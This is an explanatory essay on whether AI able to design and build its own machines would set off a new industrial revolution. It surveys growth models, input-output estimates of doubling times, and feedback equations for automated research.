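# Whether AI Will Cause a Further Industrial Revolution Once Machines Can Design and Build Their Own Tools

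## What the claim says and what would count as a new industrial revolution

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand work to powered machinery that began in Britain in the eighteenth century and later spread across much of the world. Machines have since taken over many tasks in farming, mining and manufacturing, but people still design, build, run and repair the machines. Some economists and AI researchers think this dependence on people is the main limit on production, and that ending it would start another industrial revolution, perhaps a much faster one. Others think no such turning point exists, either because the slowest tasks in an economy limit how fast it grows or because industrial change has always been gradual.

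The threshold claim is that a new industrial revolution starts when machines can both build and design the machines that production needs. The first ability, reproduction, means that machines make more machines with no human labour at any stage. The second, design, means that they also work out what the next machines should be and how to make them.

### Machines that make machines

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, the work people do, and capital, the lasting equipment people make and use to produce other things, such as factories, power plants, chips and lathes. A lathe is a machine tool, a machine that shapes parts for other machines, so in a limited sense machines have been making machines for a long time. But they have never made the machinists who operate them, so a firm that keeps buying lathes without hiring anyone will soon have lathes standing idle.

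MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world's stock of machines does not grow explosively because machines and workers complement each other, and the supply of workers eventually limits what extra machines can add. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that this limit also holds back investment. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff a great many extra factories. Binder argues that AGI (AI able to do the work people can do, at a competitive cost) would remove the limit. Robots and the chips that control them are capital goods, so an economy with AGI could manufacture its own workforce and put far more of its output back into growing.

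This does not require a robot that copies itself. A set of machines is self-reproducing capital if together they can make more of every machine in the set. A robot arm contains motors, which contain copper wire and bearings, and it needs chips, electricity and a roof. These come from different plants, which have machines of their own. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, argues that individual robots probably could not replicate, but that a whole array of machines spread over many factories could. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) had said the same of a single large factory, which might make and assemble all of its own parts although none of the machines inside it could reproduce alone.

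World industry already fits most of that description. Every machine in use came from a factory, and other machines helped make it. The open question is whether industry could still reproduce itself without people.

### Building without designing, and designing without building

The threshold requires machines to both design and build their own tools, and they could do one without the other. In an ordinary machine shop, machines do neither on their own. An engineer draws the part, and a machinist sets up the lathe that cuts it.

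The nearest real example of machines building other machines without designing them is a plant belonging to Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots. In 1998 it replaced an earlier Fanuc factory of this kind, which had opened in 1981, failed commercially and closed. Freitas and Merkle describe a two-armed robot in the newer plant that used a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors to assemble smaller robots. Somebody had to supply the parts, so this was reproduction only in a limited sense, and people did all the design. Freitas and Merkle add that engineers had to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes separately for each product.

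If that case held across a whole economy, machines would copy themselves but never get better. This is somewhat artificial, since AI that could run every factory could presumably also improve some of them. Binder makes the assumption deliberately, to be cautious, and expects it to fail within a few doublings of output.

Designing without building would look like AI engineers giving instructions to human hands. Forethought expects a stage close to this before robots are good enough to take over, and puts a rough number on it:

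- AI guidance makes individual workers about twice as productive.
- Better organisation makes firms about three times as productive.
- Office workers who move into manual jobs double the manual workforce.

These multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold rise in physical output. The threefold gain for firms looks generous because it is based on the gap between top firms and average ones, and some of that gap presumably reflects advantages that good advice cannot supply, such as location or an established market. Whatever the right figure, the gain is limited because the number of workers would not grow along with the number of machines, though better designs could keep raising what each worker produces.

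The threshold claim describes the case in which machines can both design and build their own tools. According to Freitas and Merkle, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that by 2040 robots would be able to design and build automated factories that produce improved versions of the robots themselves.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Much of the argument is about speed, which is easiest to compare using doubling times. A quantity that grows at a constant continuous rate *g* doubles in 0.69/*g* years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). At 2 percent a year, an ordinary growth rate for a rich country, doubling takes about 35 years.

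| Continuous growth rate per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 20 |
| 69% | 1 year | about 1,000 |

In this literature, explosive growth usually means growth about ten times faster than today's, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. An economy that is 30 percent larger each year than the year before doubles in 2.6 years. It doubles a little faster if the 30 percent rate is continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every moment.

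Redesigning machines can make growth accelerate, which copying them alone cannot do. Suppose a set of automated factories can build a second set in two years. If the technology never changes, each later doubling also takes two years, and four doublings take eight. If the machines become twice as easy to make after two doublings, the remaining two take a year each, and the total falls to six years. Forethought gives the general rule that, setting aside resource shortages, the growth rate stays constant if robot technology does not change, and doubles if robots become half as difficult to make.

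### Three meanings of "industrial revolution"

People who argue about whether AI will cause an industrial revolution do not always mean the same thing by the phrase. It can mean a jump in the growth of physical output, the quantity of steel, electricity, machines and buildings an economy produces. It can mean a jump in the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces for final use, adjusted for inflation. Or it can mean a change in how factories work, without faster growth.

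Physical output and GDP can grow at very different rates, because statisticians in effect weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. If manufactured goods take half of all spending and their output doubles every year while everything else stands still, GDP grows at about 35 percent, half the 69 percent continuous growth rate that yearly doubling implies. But goods whose output doubles every year get cheaper. If their share of spending falls to a tenth, the same doubling adds only about 7 percentage points to GDP growth.

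Sectors whose productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of the economy, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to American farming, which was a huge employer in 1900 and now produces less than one percent of US GDP, largely because it became so productive while people's appetite for food stayed limited. They therefore define their forecast in terms of physical expansion. Binder does the same, arguing that an economy of self-building machines would upend the prices used to convert physical growth into GDP.

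Physical output is also the sensible test of the threshold claim, because the claim is about what machines can make. But the growth has to last. Forethought's tenfold gain from AI-directed human workers, spread over ten years, would mean growth of 23 percent a year, which is explosive by the usual definition, but the growth would then stop. A new industrial revolution could be distinguished from such a burst only after output had doubled several more times, with machines doing the work and the supply of human labour no longer limiting growth.

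The label "fourth industrial revolution" belongs with the third meaning, a change in how factories work. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularized the phrase around the Forum's 2016 meeting in Davos. The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016) quotes Schwab describing the new technologies as "first and foremost tools made by people for people", which is close to the opposite of the threshold claim.

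In *The next industry revolution will not be televised*, which the Forum published for the same meeting, Coleman announced that the revolution had already arrived. The evidence was 4.9 billion connected devices in 2015, a forecast of 25 billion by 2020, and venture investment in robotics and AI growing by more than 70 percent a year. These figures measure the spread of a technology, not faster growth in output. Coleman also worried about a shortage of people able to design, build and maintain the new systems, and cited a forecast that American graduates would fill only about 30 percent of 1.4 million computing jobs. An economy with that shortage still depends on people for this work, so it has not crossed the threshold.

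### Where the idea came from

*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about self-reproducing machines, finds the idea in Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator watches machines make machines in Manchester and feels something like awe. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote in an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper, included in *Canterbury Pieces*, that machinery was already "employed in begetting machinery", but that machines would depend on people for the survival of their kind until they had reproductive organs of their own. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler suggested that machines might reproduce collectively, an idea similar to the modern argument. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Von Neumann's design has a constructor that builds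 whatever its instructions describe, a copier that duplicates the instructions, and a controller that runs both and places the copied instructions inside the new machine. Given a description of itself, the whole assembly produces a working duplicate. Von Neumann also argued that below a certain level of complication a machine can only make simpler machines, while above it a machine can make equally or more complicated ones. This threshold is a logical one, since the imagined machine floats in a reservoir of ready-made parts, without anyone having to mine ore or pay for power.

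Von Neumann's machine does not have to invent anything either. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for AI systems doing the research that produces better AI. Good's argument does not involve factories, but engineers continued to explore the idea of factories that reproduce themselves. A 1980 NASA study planned one for the Moon, and Freitas and Merkle reproduce remarks attributed to the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, who expected a tool factory able to reproduce its own essential parts to revolutionise production throughout the economy. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse used the term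 "industrial explosion" for the combination of machine design and self-replication, in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. Forethought used the term in the same way that year.

### Four positions

There are four competing positions. Binder argues that machines able to reproduce without workers could double physical output about once a year using 2017 production methods, so they would not need to design their own tools to cause an industrial revolution. Others hold that design is decisive, because only better machines can keep raising the growth rate. Some economists expect no sharp break, because every process contains weak links, tasks that stay slow or costly and limit everything that depends on them. A fourth group sees little reason to expect AI to differ from steam, electricity and computers, which each took decades to change how much people produced.

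## The case that copying alone is enough

Economists often model output as *K*^0.35 × *L*^0.65. *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *L* is the work people do, and the exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Doubling both *K* and *L* doubles output, but doubling only *K* raises it by about 27 percent (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27), because there are too few people to run the extra machines. Doubling output with the same workforce would take about seven times as many machines and buildings.

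Machines also wear out. Suppose they lose 7 percent of their value a year, the existing stock is worth a year and a half of output, and the country invests a fifth of its output. The stock grows at first, but each new machine adds less output than the one before, and replacement costs keep rising. Growth stops once output is about 41 percent above its starting level, because replacing worn-out machines then uses all the investment. Even if people could consume nothing and invest everything, output would level off at about 3.4 times its starting level.

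This is why invention is so central to growth theory. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) attributes rich countries' continued growth since the Industrial Revolution to new technology that raises each worker's productivity by about 2 percent a year. Binder accepts that theory only for an economy that cannot manufacture its own workforce.

### Growth when factories can make workers

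If machines do all the work, the labour in the formula becomes another product that factories turn out. Doubling the capital stock then doubles everything production needs, so output doubles too. The growth rate is

*g* = *s*/*v* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that goes back into production, *v* is the capital-output ratio (the value of the machines and buildings needed to produce one unit of output a year) and *d* is the share of the stock that wears out each year. With the same figures as before, *v* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.07, the results are very different:

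| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 60% | 1.2 years |
| Half | 26% | 2.6 years |
| A fifth | 6% | 11 years |
| About a tenth | 0 | never |

About the first tenth of output goes to replacements, so cutting reinvestment to a fifth slows growth about ninefold rather than fivefold.

The formula has no term for invention. Trammell and Korinek write it as *sA* − *d*, where *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year (two-thirds in this example). The economist Pascual Restrepo arrives at a similar relation in *We Won't be Missed*. He concludes that if computers can do all economically valuable work, output eventually rises in proportion to computing power and labour, and the expansion of computing power drives growth.

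The machines do not have to replace people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy where machines can make capital goods by themselves but people still help produce what consumers buy. If half the machines make more machines, the capital stock in the example grows at 26 percent a year. If the formula with exponents 0.35 and 0.65 still describes consumer goods, their output grows at 0.35 times that rate, or about 9 percent. If machines and people are harder to swap than that formula implies, consumption stays close to the pace that human labour allows, even though physical output could grow explosively.

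Who makes the robots does matter. The economists Mookherjee and Ray worked out the condition for robots to multiply without human help, which they call the von Neumann singularity condition. Trammell and Korinek give a simplified version. Suppose a robot does only half of a worker's job in the robot factory, and one more worker there, with unlimited equipment, would add 1.6 units of robot labour. One more robot then adds only 0.8 units, which is less than it uses up. Robots can still raise maximum output in that case, but the number of people limits it, so growth stops. If the worker would add 3 units, a robot adds 1.5, and the robot workforce can grow by itself.

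The formula also assumes that production needs nothing in fixed supply, but land is an obvious exception. Trammell and Korinek treat natural resources as an input that earns 5 percent of income, which makes output rise slightly less than in proportion to capital. Growth from copying without new technology must then end eventually, though the end would be very distant. In the example above, with everything reinvested, growth would still be about 40 percent a year after the capital stock had doubled ten times. It would end much sooner if production needed a resource that extra machines could not replace.

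Robin Hanson, whose work economists often cite for this position, assumed far less favourable returns. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced an early version of the model, and the numbers come from a later paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent. Before computers can replace workers, the world economy grows at 4.3 percent a year. Afterwards, labour's exponent passes to computers, which gives them 0.27, and the growth rate becomes

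(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

or a doubling every 18 months. The 0.01 is general technological progress. The 0.347 is the rate at which computer prices fall if they halve every two years.

The 45 percent growth rate depends mostly on that last number. With flat computer prices, the formula gives 0.01/0.23, or about 4 percent a year, which is no faster than before. So Hanson's model supports the idea that a workforce of machines could expand as fast as demand for it, but growth of 45 percent a year requires someone to keep finding ways to make computers cheaper. Hanson meant the diminishing returns as a cautious assumption, and without them copying could sustain growth by itself. Some of his other assumptions are less cautious, since capital never wears out and new machines are ready instantly. The model also allows for jobs that only people can do. If these keep an exponent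 of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

In Hanson's account, machines that can replace workers may be possible long before anybody builds many of them, and the change comes when they cost less than the workers do. Trammell and Korinek add that rising wages would eventually make such machines worth building even if they never got cheaper. On this view, an economy could cross the threshold because relative prices changed, without a new invention at that moment.

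### Von Neumann's growth rate and Leontief's tables

A single capital-output ratio hides the question of which machines make which. A steelworks needs machines, and a machine factory needs steel. John von Neumann, who also described the self-copying automaton, dealt with this in a growth model that appeared in English in 1945. The method has four steps:

1. Write down a recipe for each industry: the materials it uses up and the equipment it must own to produce one unit a year.
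2. Assume that people consume nothing, so that all output becomes material for other industries, replaces worn-out equipment or adds new equipment.
3. Look for a mix of industries in which every industry can grow at the same rate, with no shortages and nothing left over.
4. That shared rate is the fastest the economy can sustain, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate.

Take an economy with two industries. Each new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. A steelworks needs one machine for every 20 tonnes it makes a year, and a machine factory needs one machine for every machine it makes a year. Machines wear out at 7 percent a year. To turn out one machine a year, the economy therefore needs one machine in the factory and half a machine in the steelworks, or 1.5 altogether. Each machine in use supports the production of 1/1.5 machines a year, and 0.07 of a machine goes to replacement:

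*g* = 1/1.5 − 0.07 = 0.60

The growth rate is the same as before, but the 1.5 now comes from the recipes. Of 150 machines, 50 work in the steelworks and make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year. The other 100 turn this steel into 100 new machines. Of these, 10.5 are replacements and 89.5 add to the stock, which grows by about 60 percent a year.

Growth depends heavily on how the machines are divided between the steelworks and the factory. If 100 were in the steelworks and only 50 in the factory, three-quarters of the steel would have no use, and the stock of machines would at first grow at 26 percent. Adding robots also affects growth. Suppose every ten machines need one robot to run them, and a robot takes as much steel and factory time to build as a machine. The economy then needs 1.65 units of equipment for each unit it makes a year, and growth falls to 54 percent. This slowdown comes entirely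 from the capacity that factories use to build the robots.

For a real economy, the recipes come from input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. According to Binder, statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners used the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise.

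With several hundred industries the calculation is the same, though it takes a computer. If *x* is the list of outputs, the balance is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *A* holds the materials each industry uses, *D* its replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment it must own. A standard theorem about such tables guarantees a fastest growth rate *g* and a mix of industries that can sustain it. The entries are in dollars, but dollars serve only as a unit here. Doubling the price of steel would change the entries for steel without changing the growth rate.

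### The calculation for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applied this method to the American economy. The tables are for 2017, the most recent year with full detail, and cover about 400 industries. Government figures also show what equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder also added the public roads, water systems and power plants that private industry relies on, which raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

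To replace human labour, Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees by running almost continuously. Every job also needs computing power, whether or not it needs a body. A server with eight AI chips, plus its share of a data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The number of workers replaced depends on Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and that estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

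The results depend on how many hours plants run:

| How plants operate | Labour free | Robots and computers at central cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

These are continuous growth rates per year. At 0.79, output doubles in about ten and a half months, and at 0.46 in a year and a half. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, since robots could maintain equipment faster than people do, but tools would still wear out and machines would still need to cool.

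Replacing labour takes only a small share of output in the fastest-growing mix, with robot manufacturing at 1.4 percent and data centres at 0.5 percent. Construction rises from about 5 percent of output to nearly 20, and machinery from 1 percent to 17. Today's economy makes far too little of either to switch to this mix at once. The growth rate of 0.79 also leaves out construction delays, scarcer minerals and fuels, and household consumption. In Binder's illustration, these together lower the rate to 0.32, a doubling in a little over two years.

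The weakest estimate here is how much computing an artificial worker needs. At the central estimate, the data-centre equipment to replace one person costs about $3,300. If AI needed a thousand times more computing, the equipment would cost $3.3 million, far more than the machinery most workers use. In a reply to critics, Binder, posting on a forum as djbinder, agreed that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but expected computing costs to fall before long. They may well fall, but that would take better technology, so copying alone would not be enough in this case.

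The capital figures may also make the result look better than it is, because government statistics value each machine after deducting for wear and ageing. A machine halfway through its life may count for half its original price and still produce as much as a new one. An economy that doubled every year would have hardly any old machines, so it could need more dollars of equipment per unit of output than these figures imply. On the other hand, part of the official deduction for ageing reflects machines becoming obsolete, which would not happen if technology stood still.

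To check whether the result was specific to the United States, Binder repeated the calculation for 18 OECD countries, using the OECD's own tables and treating labour as free. Ireland came out at 1.14, because multinationals book profits there that its factories did not earn, and the British figure looked unreliable. The other 16 ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54. The American figure was also 0.54, a little below the 0.61 that the detailed US tables give at current operating hours, because the OECD data have only 45 industries. This is decent evidence that the United States is not a special case, but weaker evidence for the method, since any error in how statisticians value capital would probably appear in most of these countries. Binder left out China for lack of reliable data but expected somewhat faster growth there, since Chinese industry uses more labour.

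### Old methods could be faster than new ones

American industrial firms chose their current methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they use a lot of durable equipment and few workers. This is the opposite of what suits an economy where labour is cheap and capital is scarce. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast growth could be with other methods that already exist or once did.

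Some of the savings are easy to accept. Robots need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Removing these gives a growth rate of 0.88 even after allowing for construction time, which Binder assumes AI would shorten. More speculative savings come from running every plant nearly as well as the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more labour in place of machines. A 30-year machine makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because output would grow a billionfold before the machine wore out. With all of these changes, the rate reaches about 1.3 to 1.4.

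The von Neumann growth rate of the United States, with labour treated as free, has more than halved over the past seven decades. During that time, engineers found ways to replace workers with equipment, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed for each unit of output. Binder suggests that a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

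Binder then had a computer choose the best method for each of 97 comparable goods from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. The rate is 1.12 if the calculation includes only goods that can be measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours and leaves out what exists for human workers. It is 1.7 to 1.8 if the calculation includes all 97 goods and assumes better management and shorter-lived equipment. The central estimate is between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months.

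The lower end deserves more trust. The AI model Claude estimated the limits on how cheaply engineers could build short-lived equipment, without any measurements. The gains from using more labour come from studies of small wage changes, which may be a poor guide to a collapse in labour costs. This also may not count as copying. It requires no new science, but nobody has ever built a 1947 steel mill for robots to run, so someone would have to design it.

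### Two rougher estimates

In Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to direct them. Both methods give about a year.

One estimate compares the value of the equipment in American factories with what those factories add to the economy each year. The note prints the formula upside down, as yearly production divided by capital, but its worked example correctly divides capital by production, so a $1 billion factory that adds $0.5 billion a year takes two years to pay for another like itself. The note's 2022 figures are $2.6 billion of production from $5.4 billion of capital. These must be trillions, because US GDP was $29 trillion in 2024 and $2.6 billion is only about a hundredth of one percent of that. In trillions, manufacturing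 makes up roughly a tenth of GDP and owns about a fifth of the $27 trillion of private capital in the official data that Binder used.

The error does not affect the ratio, which is 2.1 either way. If depreciation is 7 percent and all output is reinvested, the growth formula gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years for that ratio. Forethought cuts the doubling time from two years to one by assuming that skilled AI management would make factories two to four times as productive. Running them day and night also helps, though according to the note this would mainly offset the cost of labour. So the one-year figure includes a good deal of improvement as well as copying. The method also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, although Binder's tables include them.

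The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to between one and two years, because robots multiplying that fast would need new factories, and building those in a hurry is expensive. It then lowers the estimate to about a year to account for cheaper AI labour in robot production.

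I would be tempted to discard this one.

Davidson and Hadshar rightly give this method less weight. The $40,000 is what work is worth while workers are scarce, and that price could fall as robots multiplied. Robots also need other machines to work with. In the formula at the start of this section, doubling only the robots raises output by 57 percent, so the other machines must double too for output to double.

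The agreement between these estimates and Binder's is weaker evidence than it seems. Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, for suggesting the factory comparison, and Arnscheidt also did early work on the project behind Binder's series. Hanson's 18 months comes from falling computer prices, so it does not separately confirm that copying alone would be this fast.

### Everything depends on full automation

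All these growth rates assume that machines already do every job in producing capital goods, including mining, smelting, construction, transport and repair. djbinder told critics that the calculation assumes researchers have finished developing the AI and the robots. It does not require machines to replace babysitters or lawyers, because factories can multiply without either.

Binder concludes from this that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". The input-output tables do make it hard to argue that an economy without a labour limit would grow at only 2 or 3 percent because it lacked equipment. But they contain no information about whether machines can take over the last jobs in a mine or a chip factory.

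Partial automation would still allow a large burst of growth. Binder argues that if people had to keep doing one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That is a little over four doublings, or just under four years at a rate of 0.79. The argument assumes that the freed workers can all learn the remaining task and get to where it needs doing. Once labour ran short again, growth would stall unless machines took over the last task as well. Binder expects AI to have solved that problem by then, which is plausible, but continued copying would then depend on invention.

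None of this gives a probability. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Trammell and Korinek decline to give their own odds and refer readers to Erdil and Besiroglu, who in 2023 estimated about a 50 percent chance that growth would become at least ten times faster if AGI arrives this century.

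## The case that machine design is what makes growth accelerate

Copying alone gives fast but steady growth, because the number of machines that one machine can build in a year never changes. Better designs raise that number. In the earlier example with all output reinvested, halving the equipment needed to build each machine would raise growth from 60 percent a year to 126 percent.

Human engineers could do this, but probably too slowly to matter. Trammell and Korinek show that in a fully automated economy with steady technological progress, the growth rate itself rises by the same percentage each year as technology improves. At 2 percent a year, roughly the recent human pace, the growth rate would take 35 years to double. An economy that started out growing at 60 percent a year would by then be more than a billion times larger, though it would more likely have run out of room before that.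 So design makes a noticeable difference only if designing also gets faster. People who think design is decisive expect it to, because machines would do the research and each improvement would help them make the next one.

### The feedback equation

Let *y* be the level of technology, starting at 1, and suppose its rate of improvement depends only on how good it already is:

d*y*/d*t* = *y*^(1−*b*)

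Dividing by *y* gives the growth rate, *y*^(−*b*), which falls as technology improves if *b* is positive and rises if *b* is negative. The general solution is *y* = (1 + *bt*)^(1/*b*), except at *b* = 0, where growth is exponential. Time is in units that make the starting growth rate 100 percent per unit, so for a technology that begins by improving 20 percent a year, one unit is five years.

| *b* | Solution | *y* at *t* = 1 | *y* at *t* = 1.9 | *y* at *t* = 10 | Each doubling takes |
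|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)^2 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 | 41% longer than the one before |
| 0 | e^*t* | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,000 | the same time |
| −0.5 | (1 − *t*/2)^−2 | 4 | 400 | no value | 29% less time than the one before |

With *b* at −0.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, the next 0.41 and the one after that 0.29. The infinite series of shrinking intervals adds up to exactly 2, so the equation gives no finite value at *t* = 2, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone in this literature expects a real quantity to become infinite, and the usual reading is that the equation stops describing the world some time before then.

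An earlier forecast gives reason for caution. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. Their curve put the singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population growth has instead been slowing since the late 1960s.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

In practice, *b* is the difference between two effects. Research uses up the easiest ideas, which raises *b*, while better technology can supply more research effort, which lowers it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of the first effect in AI: researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and worked out how to balance a model's size against the amount of data, and they can't make either discovery again.

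The economist Charles Jones put both into an equation in 1995:

d*y*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *y*^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much more research gets done when researchers are added, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With a fixed number of human researchers, *b* equals β, so progress slows.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers the case where the researchers are AI systems. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of these systems, so *L* rises in proportion to *y*, and *b* becomes β − λ. Growth then accelerates if λ is larger than β. Ord points out that this accounts for more researchers but not smarter ones, which makes it something of a lower bound.

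The ratio λ/β is the number of times technology doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles once. Researchers estimate it by dividing the growth of a technology by the growth of the effort behind it.

| Field | Doublings of technology per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 |
| Whole economy, corrected for a decline in researchers' average ability | about 3/5 |
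| AI software | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

Trammell and Korinek take their figures for the whole economy and for semiconductors from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. Across the whole economy, doubling technology has taken three doublings of research, or eight times the effort. Machines that became twice as efficient would supply only twice the effort, far too little to keep progress from slowing.

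Semiconductors look very different, although the estimate of 5 rests on the assumption that the industry owed nothing to discoveries made elsewhere. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes its software estimate from work by Davidson and Houlden, and that estimate ranges from clear slowdown to very sharp acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

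These numbers all describe human research and could be different for machines. Trammell and Korinek suggest that a larger budget could be used to build one large, well-connected system, whereas today it is used to hire more people, who communicate slowly with each other. A laboratory could also run many copies of its best researcher, while a growing human profession has to recruit less able people. Both changes would raise the ratio. Copying the best researcher might raise it from 1/3 to about 3/5, the corrected figure in the table, but Trammell and Korinek give no estimate for larger systems.

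### Machines that do research but not production

Trammell and Korinek consider what happens if machines take over research while factories and offices still need people. If the whole-economy ratio of one-third applies, the feedback is too weak to sustain growth on its own, so long-run growth still depends on population growth. Automating research raises the long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growing at 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 0.33 percent to 0.5 percent, which is too small an increase to count as an industrial revolution.

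There could still be a large temporary burst. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. These virtual researchers could work on automating the rest of the economy, so the burst might last long enough to end the dependence on people. The finding that automated research is not transformative by itself is therefore less reassuring to sceptics than it sounds.

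The feedback equation omits two other obstacles. Research may depend on experiments that have to be done in sequence, in which case adding researchers eventually stops making it faster. Inventors also need time to profit from an invention before a better one replaces it. If inventions arrived ever faster, that time would shrink towards zero and private firms would stop funding research. In some models that include this second obstacle, automating research does not raise growth at all. The obstacle is financial, though, so a government could choose to fund the research instead.

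### Several loops at once

The equation has only one technology in it, but better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive.

Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises the yearly output of software research by 0.5 percent and that of chip research by 0.6 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips raises chip research by 0.5 percent and software research by 0.6 percent. If only software improves, each 1 percent improvement yields only 0.5 percent more progress, so the growth rate falls. If both improve by 1 percent, each field makes 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 percent more progress, and growth accelerates. Two feedback loops can therefore produce explosive growth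 together even if each would fade on its own. In general, growth is explosive if the table of all such effects has a dominant eigenvalue, a single number for their combined strength, above 1. Here it is 1.1.

Davidson and Halperin's model also contains an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. A simpler model in Trammell and Korinek's paper shows how much this can matter. If output is *y* × *K*^α, where *K* is the stock of machines, then a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises that stock by 1/(1 − α) percent. That is about 1.5 percent if α is 0.35 and 10 percent if α is 0.9. If the machines also do the research, growth becomes explosive once λ/β exceeds 1 − α:

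- With α at 0.35, the ratio has to exceed 0.65.
- With α at 0.9, it has to exceed 0.1.
- With α at 0.95, which leaves 5 percent of income for land and other natural resources, it has to exceed 0.05.

A whole-economy ratio of one-third is too low for growth to accelerate when α is 0.35, but high enough once α exceeds about two-thirds. So as machines take over more of production, growth can accelerate even if their research is less productive.

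Davidson and colleagues then calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. In this scenario, most of the economy would still depend on people when the explosion began.

How far this result can be relied on depends on a few assumptions, the most important of which is that software research becomes fully automated. A forum post, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, observes that many predictions of an explosion require machines to take over some kind of work completely. If AI agents run into diminishing returns before that point, laboratories would give them the work they do best and keep paying people to do the rest, and those people could still slow the process. Davidson and colleagues allow for bottlenecks and find that the result still holds if automation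 spreads to further tasks quickly enough, but that speed is also an assumption.

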